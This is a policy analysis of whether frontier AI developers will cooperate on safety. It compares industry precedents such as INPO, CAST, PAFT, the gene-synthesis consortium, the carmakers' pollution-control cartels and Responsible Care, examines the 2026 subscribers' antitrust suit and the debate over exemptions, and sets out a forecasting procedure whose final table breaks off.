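Two crashes in 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 and TWA Flight 800, killed 340 people and led the White House to set up a commission on aviation safety. In February 1997 the commission called for cutting the rate of fatal accidents by 80% within ten years. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) had the same 80% goal, so the goal came from the government. Government agencies also sat on the team.

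Boeing and the companies behind Airbus had worked together once before, when they began studying a very large airliner in 1993. They abandoned the study in 1995, and Airbus later built the A380 without Boeing. A forecaster in 1996 would have had to decide whether this suggested that the companies could work together or that they couldn't. Nobody appears to have counted any joint papers, joint patents or staff moves between them from before 1997.

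CAST studies accident data, looks for dangers that are common or growing, and recommends ways to reduce them. Airlines adopt the measures voluntarily. The team can't punish anyone, although one of its members, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can turn a recommendation into a regulation.

The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) along with new aircraft, regulations and other work, and nobody has separated their effects. Boeing and Airbus deserve only part of the credit for CAST's contribution, because many of its measures were for airlines and their crews to carry out.

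CAST was seven years old when the trade dispute began, so the case shows only that existing cooperation can survive a conflict. The dispute was also between governments, and neither manufacturer was asking a court to remove the other's leaders, whereas Musk asked a court to remove OpenAI's. Both manufacturers also had little to lose from CAST, because better crew training doesn't restrict which of them an airline buys from.

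### Makers of chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were the standard refrigerants for half a century until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to cut CFC production. Manufacturers needed substitutes, and nobody could sell a new refrigerant widely without knowing whether it was poisonous.

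Four large producers, Allied-Signal, Atochem, DuPont and ICI, began planning the tests together. In November 1987 the main producers met in New York and formed the Program for Alternative Fluorocarbon Toxicity Testing (PAFT). It had about 15 members at first. *Industry's cooperative effort to test the health and safety* counts 17 sponsors and describes them as all the major refrigerant producers in the world. Derelanko, a toxicologist at Allied-Signal, writes in *Toxicity Testing of Alternatives* that the purpose was to get the toxicity data sooner.

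The tests ran in four phases, from quick studies that could rule out a dangerous chemical to long studies of cancer and reproduction in rats. A minister told the UK Parliament that by July 1990 four consortia were testing seven possible substitutes, while a companion programme studied how the chemicals would affect the atmosphere. The minister said that Britain's two CFC makers were playing a full part, "consistent with their commercial priorities". The testing programme was nearly complete by late 1995.

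Refrigerants contain small amounts of impurities that differ with the manufacturing process, so a list of one company's impurities might reveal its methods to competitors. Each company therefore gave its list to an independent accounting firm. The firm combined the lists and gave the toxicologists only the names of the impurities and the highest levels that might occur, so that they could judge whether those levels were safe. AI developers could report dangerous incidents to one another in much the same way, without revealing which company each incident came from.

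PAFT didn't need much enforcement because every member wanted the results, and sharing the work was cheaper than having each company repeat the same studies. The pressure came from the treaty, since a company that stayed out of PAFT would still have had to stop making CFCs.

Since 1972 the producers had jointly funded research on what happens to CFCs in the atmosphere, through a panel at their American trade association. The panel had existed for about 15 years before they formed PAFT, so it can't explain why they acted in 1987, though it may have helped them organise within two months. As with the utilities, there is apparently no record of which pairs of producers had shared papers, patents or staff.

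The new refrigerants came to market within ten years, and most of those in commercial use are not very toxic. That is a safety result, although nobody seems to have estimated how many injuries the joint tests prevented. The treaty is the main reason the ozone layer is recovering. Several of the substitutes also turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down too. PAFT was set up to test the chemicals for toxicity, and good results on those tests did not mean the chemicals were safe in every respect.

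### Companies that make DNA to order

A laboratory can order a gene over the internet by sending the gene's sequence to a company that builds DNA, and a criminal could order genes from a dangerous virus the same way. According to *Double-Edged DNA* in Issues in Science and Technology, about 50 companies sold gene-length DNA in 2010, and five of them had more than 80% of the market.

Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace the DNA synthesis industry's worry to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from ordered DNA. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The statute defined the virus so broadly that manufacturers feared breaking the law by accident. In June 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to order a short,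 harmless piece of smallpox DNA to a house in London.

That summer seven companies formed the International Consortium for Polynucleotide Synthesis to prevent misuse and to lobby for sensible rules before anything bad happened. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but the consortium depended on volunteers and gradually stopped working.

By 2009 the gene-synthesis industry had two rival plans for screening orders. A separate association of five German companies had drafted a code under which software would compare each order with known sequences and a human expert would review any worrying match. DNA2.0 and GeneArt, the two largest suppliers, proposed a cheaper system that used only software and a frequently updated list of dangerous sequences. Other companies objected that this was weaker than their existing screening, and DNA2.0 and GeneArt dropped the idea by September.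 Lok's *Gene-makers put forward security standards* quotes John Mulligan of Blue Heron, another supplier, as saying "It is hard to get competing companies to agree on anything" at the November meeting that completed the German code.

Mulligan's company joined a different agreement about two weeks later. On 19 November 2009, Blue Heron, DNA2.0, GeneArt, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). The IGSC's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* puts the five companies' share of world gene synthesis capacity at about 80%.

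The IGSC's protocol was almost the same as the German code, including the use of a human expert. The main disagreement was about control. Blue Heron and GeneArt objected that the German code left technical decisions to an expert group that did not answer to the companies. The IGSC's members wrote their protocol in secret, and smaller firms worried that they would have no say in later changes. Critics of the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI have made a similar complaint.

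Under the protocol, members compare every gene order with databases of dangerous sequences, check who the customer is, refuse orders for the most dangerous material and keep records for eight years. Enforcement is weak. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that a company has to show it can screen orders before it joins but doesn't have to pass another test afterwards. The German association had considered testing its members' screening by sending them fake orders.

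Kane and Parker (2024), in *Screening State of Play*, approached 56 organisations and interviewed 18, of which 14 were IGSC members. No two companies seemed to screen in exactly the same way, and only seven of the providers evaluated their own screening regularly or at random. The organisations that agreed to talk may well be more careful than the rest.

No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to make a biological weapon, but that was also true before 2009, so it doesn't show whether screening has prevented any. The share of orders screened is easier to measure. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites experts' estimate that suppliers still don't screen 20% of orders. If the IGSC's founders had about 80% of capacity in 2009, the screened share of the market may hardly have changed since, although capacity and orders are different measures.

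Writers on the industry disagree about why the other gene suppliers stay out. *Double-Edged DNA* argued in 2010 that screening was so cheap that a company had nothing to gain by avoiding it, and that large customers would insist on it. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) reports that two decades of voluntary measures have not been enough. Software for checking sequences is now free, but checking a customer by hand costs about $14, and companies that do it can lose business to those that don't. The later account is more convincing because it has 16 more years of evidence and the number of gene suppliers has grown to about 200.

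The US government has added some of the missing enforcement. On 5 November 2026 it issued a policy that requires anyone with federal money for life-science research to buy DNA from certified suppliers. A federal agency will test those suppliers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Privately funded buyers can still use any supplier.

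### Whether the 2006 consortium predicted the 2009 one

DNA synthesis is the only one of the four cases in which some companies had a recorded tie and others did not. Three of the IGSC's five founders, Blue Heron, GeneArt and Integrated DNA Technologies, had belonged to the 2006 consortium, so three of the ten pairs of founders had an earlier tie. The 2006 consortium's seven members formed 21 pairs, and the other 18 did not found the IGSC together.

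The likelihood ratio depends almost entirely on which other companies go into the comparison.

| Companies compared | IGSC pairs with the earlier tie | Other pairs with the earlier tie | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 9 that joined either consortium | 3 of 10 | 18 of 26 | 0.43 |
| Those 9 and the 5 in the German association | 3 of 10 | 18 of 81 | 1.35 |
| All 50 or so in the industry | 3 of 10 | 18 of 1,215 | 20 |

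Both rows give misleading results for the same tie, which looks like evidence against cooperation in the top row and very strong evidence for it in the bottom row. The top row leaves out every company that joined neither consortium, and including those companies would make the tie look useful. The bottom row includes dozens of small suppliers that the market leaders were never likely to invite, so it mostly measures company size. A fair comparison would use companies large enough to have been invited in 2009, but no list of them seems to exist.

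A forecaster who studies AI developers has fewer pairs to choose from, since five companies make only ten. But adding Microsoft and Amazon would raise the number to 21, and in most of the new pairs both companies would be members of the Frontier Model Forum. This is another reason to settle the list of companies in advance.

### A shared threat as the better predictor

Perhaps earlier ties mattered little, and the companies cooperated because something threatened all of them at once. The timing supports this. The utilities decided to act within about two months of Three Mile Island, the CFC makers formed PAFT two months after the treaty, and the DNA companies formed their first consortium the same summer as the *Guardian* story. CAST began the year the White House commission's report came out. The CFC makers' research panel and the utilities' research institute had already existed for years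 without leading to similar cooperation.

The pattern looks neater in hindsight than it was. The DNA industry had so many alarms between 2002 and 2009 that an agreement on almost any date would have followed one fairly closely. The IGSC formed more than three years after the *Guardian* story. The event nearest to its formation was the release of the government's draft guidelines eight days later, which the companies knew were coming.

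A more serious problem is that all four cases ended in cooperation. Calculating a likelihood ratio for a shared threat would also require a list of the accidents and new laws that led to no joint action, and no such list seems to exist. Even when companies respond together, the result may be weak, as critics say of Responsible Care, the programme chemical makers set up after the Bhopal disaster.

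Several start-ups are building new kinds of nuclear reactor, and an accident at any of them could damage the whole industry, as Place warned Camacho. Yet of the nine companies in a federal programme to get such reactors running quickly, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Some of the others said they might join later. One, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before it knew how the government would oversee small reactors. The start-ups face the same danger as the utilities did, but most have never run a reactor or lived through an accident. They also have investors to satisfy and more immediate uses for their money.

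A threat seems to lead to cooperation most readily when three things are true:

- Harm caused by one company falls on its rivals too. This was true of nuclear power. It is less true of aircraft, because when regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, Airbus's planes kept flying.
- Somebody outside the industry can make it costly to stay out. For the utilities it was an insurer, for the CFC makers a treaty, and for the DNA companies a few large customers and, from 2027, a government that pays for research.
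- The joint work has its own money and staff. INPO had $11 million in its first full year, while the DNA companies' first consortium relied on volunteers and faded away.

The first condition is uncertain for AI. If one developer's model caused a disaster, governments might restrict all five developers, or customers might switch to a competitor. A forecaster could look at how rivals' share prices moved after smaller incidents. If they fell along with the responsible company's, investors thought the danger was shared. If they rose, a bigger accident might give the rivals a reason not to cooperate.

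The nuclear case is a limited guide to AI because utilities that could not take each other's customers had nothing to lose commercially by sharing what they knew. INPO did survive the opening of wholesale electricity markets in parts of the country in the late 1990s, which made some of its members competitors. CAST similarly survived the trade dispute. But in both cases the cooperation was already well established when the conflict began, whereas AI developers would have to start cooperating while they compete.

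None of the four agreements asked companies to take step 5 on the scale of cooperation, holding back a product for safety. INPO comes closest to step 4, since its members follow common requirements and people from outside each plant check that they do. The IGSC has common requirements without the regular checks. CAST mainly shares findings, and PAFT ran joint tests. The CFC makers gave up a profitable product, but governments made them do it, and the companies cooperated only on finding a replacement. These cases therefore do not directly support a forecast that AI developers will agree among themselves to slow down.

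A shared threat and an earlier tie also affect a forecast differently. A threat to all five developers changes the base rate, because it raises the chances of cooperation for all ten pairs. It doesn't show which pair will act first, but earlier ties may still help with that. The size of the effect can't be estimated from four successes, but as a rough judgement, an accident that made governments threaten every developer might double or triple the odds of cooperation for about a year. That would raise a base rate of 30% to between 46% and 56%, a larger change than any single trace among these five companies would justify.

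### Traces before and cooperation after

| Industry | Direct rivals? | Recorded ties beforehand | What set cooperation off | Cooperation afterwards | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear operators | No, mostly regional monopolies | A shared research institute; no record by pair | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | INPO, 1979; now every US utility with a nuclear plant | Inspections; insurers take account of them | No accident since; fewer shutdowns, according to a model |
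| Boeing and Airbus | Yes | An abandoned joint study, 1993–95; otherwise no record | Crashes in 1996 and a White House commission | CAST, 1997; both were members by 2008 | None of its own; the FAA can regulate | Risk of death on US flights down 83%, 1998–2008, with several causes |
| CFC makers | Yes | Joint atmospheric research from 1972; no record by pair | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | PAFT, 1987; up to 17 producers | Little needed | Substitutes on sale within ten years; injuries prevented unknown |
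| DNA suppliers | Yes | 2006 consortium, which included three of the five founders | Fear of misuse and of badly designed rules | IGSC, 2009; five founders with about 80% of capacity | A test on joining, none required later | About 20% of orders still unscreened in 2026 |

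## Industries whose ties held safety measures back

Companies have also pooled patents, shared committees and done joint research before agreeing to delay safety measures. A forecaster who sees two AI developers drawing closer should therefore consider that they could cooperate on safety or hold it back, and signs of closer ties alone do little to show which will happen. The clearest examples of delay come from carmakers.

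### The carmakers' cross-licence of 1955

In the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed that much of the smog in Los Angeles came from car exhaust. American carmakers began studying the problem together in 1953, through the Automobile Manufacturers Association. In July 1955 they signed a royalty-free cross-licence for patents on pollution controls.

There was a good case for this. Cleaner exhaust benefits everyone who breathes the air but does little for the person buying the car, so no company had much reason to develop it alone. The licence also prevented any one company from keeping a useful device from the rest. A forecaster in 1955 would probably have counted the licence as cooperation on safety.

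In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition in pollution controls. According to the government, the licence was part of a wider arrangement in which the companies would all introduce new devices on the same date and limit what they paid outsiders for patents.

One example concerned a device that stops fumes escaping from the crankcase, the lower part of the engine. The government alleged that in 1961 the companies agreed not to fit it outside California until the 1963 models. They could have fitted it to the 1962 models, and some had been willing to.

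The carmakers also allegedly agreed in early 1964 to try to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices made by independent manufacturers, which made the controls compulsory on 1966 models. By August the carmakers had announced that they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment. This is the most persuasive evidence of delay, because the technical obstacles seem to have shrunk within weeks of outsiders offering a solution.

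The companies settled in the autumn of 1969 without admitting anything. They agreed not to conspire to delay pollution controls, and to license the patents covered by the 1955 agreement to anyone, free of charge. There was no trial, so no court decided how much delay the arrangement had caused.

A free cross-licence can speed up the spread of a device that already exists, but it reduces the reward for inventing one. If every company must also wait for a common date to introduce the device, the inventor gains nothing by being early. AI developers that share safety methods could face the same problem. Sharing a new way to detect deception in models is helpful, but an agreement that nobody will use it until everybody is ready could delay its use for years.

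### Diesel exhaust in Europe

The European Commission's decision of 8 July 2021 is better evidence, because Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen all admitted taking part. Their engineers had met regularly to discuss a system that injects a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into diesel exhaust. The solution turns harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Using more of it cleans the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills.

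Between June 2009 and October 2014, the companies agreed on the size of the tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills, and shared their estimates of how much solution their cars would use. According to the Commission, this assured each company that the others would not clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The companies had agreed not to compete to do better than the emission limits, but the Commission did not accuse them of agreeing to break those limits.

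The Commission fined the Volkswagen group about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because it had never before treated an agreement that only limited technical development as a cartel.

The engineers had also standardised the tank's filler neck, discussed quality standards for the solution and worked on a shared software platform for controlling the dose, and the Commission told the companies that these raised no competition concerns. *Der Spiegel* had reported in 2017 that more than 200 employees of the German carmakers took part in about 60 joint working groups. Counting those groups or their members would not have shown an outsider which groups were limiting the tanks.

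*Colluding Against Environmental Regulation*, by Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, examines why the companies acted together. A car with an unusually small tank might attract a regulator's attention, but if several large manufacturers choose small tanks, each looks normal. The economists estimate that the companies saved money and drivers gained boot space, but that the extra pollution outweighed both benefits. AI developers could protect each other in a similar way. If all five ran only brief tests before releasing a model, a government without its own testers might mistake brief tests for good practice.

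### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a harder case because nobody has shown that its members agreed to do less on safety. The programme began in Canada in 1985, soon after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. At first the programme had no outside inspectors, and the association did not expel members for poor performance.

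*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using data on about 3,600 plants from the late 1980s to 1996. American plants have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox weighted these releases by toxicity, then compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members tended to be dirtier than non-members to begin with, and they also improved more slowly once the programme was running.

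This comparison could mislead, because the companies with the worst pollution may have had the most to gain from joining and may also have found it hardest to improve. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001, and used differences in the regulatory pressure on companies to predict which would join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

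The best evidence in the programme's favour comes from a companion study by the same two economists. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) used much the same period and approach, and found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69%, or three accidents a year for every 100 plants. An explosion at a plant does serious harm to the company that owns it, whereas routine pollution mostly harms other people. That may explain why members acted on accidents but neglected pollution. If so, AI developers may find it easier to cooperate on preventing thefts of their models than on preventing harms that fall mainly on the public.

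In the industry's defence, members' pollution did fall a great deal, though non-members' fell too. Members may also have reported their releases more fully than non-members, which would make them look worse. Both pollution studies end before 2005, when the association began requiring outside auditors to certify members' management systems. The studies are therefore fair tests of a programme without outside checks, but a poor guide to the later version.

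Responsible Care also protected its members' reputations. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to other companies' share prices after the programme began. If investors and the public worry less because companies have joined a programme, the companies may feel less pressure to improve. A joint pledge by AI developers could have the same effect.

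### Research joint ventures and collusion

The carmakers were doing research together before any of the alleged delays. Economists have tested whether companies that share research go on to collude, but they have mostly studied collusion over prices and output.

Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2014), in *Collusion Through Joint R&D*, studied joint ventures that American companies reported to the government under a 1984 law on cooperative research. They could not observe secret agreements, so they looked at market shares. If a joint venture only makes its members more efficient, they should be able to lower prices and take customers from other companies. If it helps them restrict sales and raise prices, they should lose customers to outsiders. A fall in the members' combined share therefore suggests collusion.

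They found that pattern among direct competitors that belonged to several of the same ventures, forming a large network. Ventures between companies that did not compete appeared to improve efficiency. Frontier developers compete directly and already meet in several bodies, so they are more like the first group.

Michelle Sovinsky's *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (2022) uses a 1993 policy change to test whether companies join research ventures partly to collude. That year, the Justice Department made confessing more attractive by promising that the first cartel member to do so would escape prosecution. This made collusion riskier but did not change the scientific value of working together. If companies formed joint ventures purely for research, the new policy should have had no effect on how many they joined.

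They became less likely to join. An earlier version, written with Eric Helland and covering ventures formed between 1986 and 2001, put the fall at about a third among telecommunications companies and makers of computers and semiconductors, and just over a quarter among oil refiners. This suggests that some companies had joined partly for the chance to collude. It doesn't prove that any particular venture was a cartel, and other changes in those industries in the early 1990s could explain part of the fall.

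Neither study measured safety, but both suggest that a tie that makes useful cooperation more likely can also make collusion more likely. A forecaster who assigns a likelihood ratio of 1.25 to several joint papers, for example, cannot tell from that ratio which of the two has become more likely.

### The subscribers' suit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their models. Their lawyers hope to represent paying subscribers across the United States (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

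The case, Buist v. Anthropic, relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. The plaintiffs want an injunction and three times their losses in damages. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they have no internal documents or confidential witnesses and rely entirely on press reports and executives' public statements. The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

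The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as the proposal and his rivals' replies that day as the acceptance. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed on the need to pace development and committed OpenAI to the plan's first step, and Hassabis called the essay the right path forward. Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that the plaintiffs also allege the agreement had a private side, with company representatives meeting regularly since July. The plaintiffs cite a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

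Antitrust plaintiffs usually complain that a price went up. These subscribers argue that they will pay the same price for worse models than competition would have produced. They concede that the effect hasn't shown up in any product yet, because the alleged agreement was only days old and a model takes months to develop, but they argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives.

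The subscribers don't dispute that the safety concerns are real, but they object to rivals settling the matter privately among themselves. They argue that competition holds each company responsible for the safety of its own models. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

A court will have to decide much the same question as a forecaster who codes these events. Under American law, similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to show an agreement, and plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest one. Public replies to a rival's proposal are better evidence than silence followed by similar behaviour. But the reported replies set no limit or date and reach only step 1 on the scale of cooperation, and the plaintiffs have to establish something close to step 5. They also have to persuade a court that OpenAI and SpaceXAI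 reached an understanding while opposing each other in two other cases.

By early October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had responded. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is set for 23 December. No ruling appears to have been reported by 6 December 2026, and no court has yet certified the subscribers as a class.

The Justice Department accused the carmakers of delaying safety equipment, while the subscribers accuse AI companies of delaying their products for the sake of safety. Under antitrust law, both would be agreements among competitors to hold something back, and no simple rule condemns the first and permits the second.

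### Whether safety cooperation needs an exemption

American courts condemn a few kinds of agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, without asking whether the agreement did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The argument over AI is partly about which approach courts would take to an agreement to slow down.

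*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) makes the fullest case for changing the law. An agreement to pause when a model shows dangerous abilities might be the most useful step developers could take together, but a court could see it as a restriction on output, a standard example of what the Sherman Act prohibits. Felstead applies the same reasoning to OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a responsible rival that comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting a rival would presumably require the rival's consent, which could make it an illegal agreement.

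Existing protections don't cover this well. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the current form of the 1984 law on joint research, requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying ventures and can limit damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. A 2015 law allows competitors to share information about cyber threats, but it is unclear whether it covers other dangers from AI. Felstead would like Congress to amend one of these laws and to make any permission to pause temporary and open to review.

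Amodei wrote that the government should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broader request by AI companies to Congress and regulators for an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The bill Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July 2026 mainly covers information sharing, so it might not protect a pause.

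Opponents think that the largest companies want protection from competitors. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports that Aidan Gomez, the head of the smaller AI developer Cohere, described the proposal as "a cartel by another name". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was suspicious of companies asking for both regulation and an exemption, since regulation could keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse but also propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

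Others think an exemption is unnecessary. OpenAI's Chris Lehane points to airlines, which already share sensitive safety information. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that state governments could authorise the work without Congress. The Supreme Court has long held that federal antitrust law does not block private conduct that a state has clearly authorised and actively supervises. This supervision would be an advantage here, because a state official would have to keep checking what the companies did.

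In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* published anonymous answers from a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the antitrust agencies would be useful. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. One respondent cited a 1978 case in warning against letting agencies or courts weigh safety against lost competition at all. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence.

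Companies currently have little guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. By July 2026 they were working on new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Ferguson is suspicious of an exemption, but he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, so he may not object to clearer guidance.

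The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Few of the critics object to companies warning each other about a dangerous flaw or testing each other's models, and courts would probably allow both under the rule of reason. The legal risk comes mostly from joint restraint. An exemption would remove that risk but leave the commercial obstacles. History also supports the critics' worry more than supporters sometimes admit, since the carmakers too could present their arrangement as cooperation in the public interest.

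### Cooperation out of public view

The way the subscribers' lawyers built their case gives companies a reason to say less. After Amodei called for a waiver, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and Lehane confirmed the talks. According to Stan, the plaintiffs use the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. A cautious lawyer would advise executives not to praise a rival's safety proposal online, and perhaps not to ask in public whether a plan was legal.

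Some developers would respond by cancelling their plans, and others by continuing in private. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be why Anthropic and OpenAI tested only each other's released models in 2025. That is a guess, and companies have other reasons to keep unreleased models from a competitor. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* notes that even a poorly founded fear of antitrust action can deter cooperation.

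Lawyers might delay a joint paper that recommended slower development, or ask staff to remove their employers' names from it. Committees might keep shorter minutes. Companies might tell new recruits to stop discussing work with former colleagues, so a staff move would no longer help the two companies communicate. Joint patents would change least, because there are hardly any.

How hiding affects a forecast depends on who hides. Suppose that 60% of cooperating pairs and 30% of other pairs have a trace, as in the first example of a likelihood ratio.

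| Situation | Cooperating pairs with the trace | Other pairs with the trace | Ratio if the trace is present | Ratio if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody hides anything | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.57 |
| Half of all traces disappear | 30% | 15% | 2 | 0.82 |
| Half of the cooperating pairs' traces disappear | 30% | 30% | 1 | 1 |

If every company becomes equally secretive, a trace that does appear is as informative as before, but its absence means less. If only the cooperating companies become secretive, the trace becomes useless. The actual effect is probably in between, because a pair with joint plans has more to hide from a plaintiff than other pairs do. After September 2026, forecasters should therefore move the ratios for joint papers and committee seats closer to 1, especially where the subject is the pace of development.

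Secrecy also makes helpful agreements harder to tell from harmful ones. The German carmakers' understanding about their tanks stayed hidden for years, and a private agreement between AI developers to share warnings would look much the same to outsiders.

The law can also make cooperation public. Companies that want protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act must notify the government, which publishes the members' names and the venture's purpose. Duso and colleagues could study joint ventures only because of this rule. A new exemption or a set of business review letters could produce a similar record for AI. If an exemption required public notice, forecasters would gain a trace much closer to safety cooperation than any of the existing five.

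### A checklist for telling the two kinds of agreement apart

Four questions help to separate an agreement that improves safety from one that holds it back.

- Does the agreement set a floor or a ceiling on safety effort? With a floor, any member may do more than the agreement requires, or do it sooner, without asking the others. A minimum set of tests before release is a floor. A promise not to introduce a new safeguard before a common date is a ceiling.
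- Are the terms public? Outsiders need the actual text, because a press release may describe the shared research and omit the shared timetable.
- Do outsiders verify it? The verifier should be able to see what each member does, and should not depend on the members' approval for its next contract.
- May rivals join on the same terms? If they can't, the members may be writing rules that suit themselves.

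| Agreement | Safety effort | Public terms | Outside verification | Open to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmakers' arrangement, from 1955 | Ceiling, as alleged | The licence, but not the alleged common dates | None | Independent device makers were outside it |
| Diesel tanks, 2009–14 | Ceiling | No | None | No |
| Responsible Care, before 2005 | Floor | Yes | None | Yes, through the trade association |
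| INPO, the nuclear operators' body | Floor | Inspection results are confidential | Inspectors from outside the plant, but within the industry | Every US nuclear utility belongs |
| Alleged AI slowdown, 2026 | Limits models, not safety work | Statements only, with no agreed text | None reported | Unclear |
| Standards Authority, as planned | Probably a floor | Not yet | Planned | Not to Meta at first |

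The first question matters most. Both carmaker agreements set a ceiling, and both would have been harmful even if the companies had published the terms and let every rival sign. The other questions help a forecaster judge whether an apparent floor is real. Responsible Care had public codes and was open to new members, but its members still polluted more than similar companies, so verification matters next most. INPO keeps its findings private and seems to work well, so public terms are useful but not essential.

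Open membership also carries a risk, because companies can pack the vote. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where members rejected the change by 394 votes to 390. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), the Supreme Court held that antitrust laws could apply to such conduct. The richest AI developers could control a standards body if any company could join and gain votes by sending more people.

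A joint slowdown is the hardest agreement to classify. It limits how fast models improve, which is what the subscribers object to, but it may not limit safety work. The forecaster should check whether a member could still publish a better safety test, adopt a new safeguard or stay paused longer than the others. If so, the agreement restrains the product but leaves members free to do more for safety. If a company with a safer model had to hold it back until its rivals caught up, however, the agreement would begin to resemble the carmakers' common dates.

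Companies can also start treating a minimum standard as a maximum without anybody changing the text. The German carmakers did this with emission limits, which they treated as a target that nobody should beat. Once a year, a forecaster could compare what each member of an AI agreement does with what its standard requires. If the developers that had been running longer tests than required all cut back to the minimum within a few months, the agreement would deserve a much closer look.

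## Combining the evidence into a forecast and testing it

Most likelihood ratios for traces among AI developers are judgements, and most are close to 1. Combining them takes a few lines of arithmetic. It is harder to word the question, to notice when two traces record the same thing, and to find out afterwards whether the forecast was good.

### The procedure

1. Write down the outcome, the companies and the closing date. "Will Anthropic and OpenAI both belong to a working safety standards body on 31 December 2027?" has an answer that two people can agree on. The wording should exclude agreements that limit safety effort, or a deal like the German carmakers' one on tank sizes would count as a success.
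2. Set a base rate from earlier events of the same kind, counting every pair that could have taken part.
3. Give each trace a likelihood ratio, with a low and a high value. A pair that lacks the trace gets the ratio for its absence. If nobody has looked, the ratio is 1.
4. Group the traces that share an origin, and take one ratio from each group.
5. Multiply the base-rate odds by those ratios, convert the result to a probability, and publish it with the date. Repeat the sum with the low and high values.
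6. After the closing date, score the forecast.

The middle values below come from the evidence on each trace, and the ranges are rough judgements.

| Evidence about a pair | Likelihood ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|
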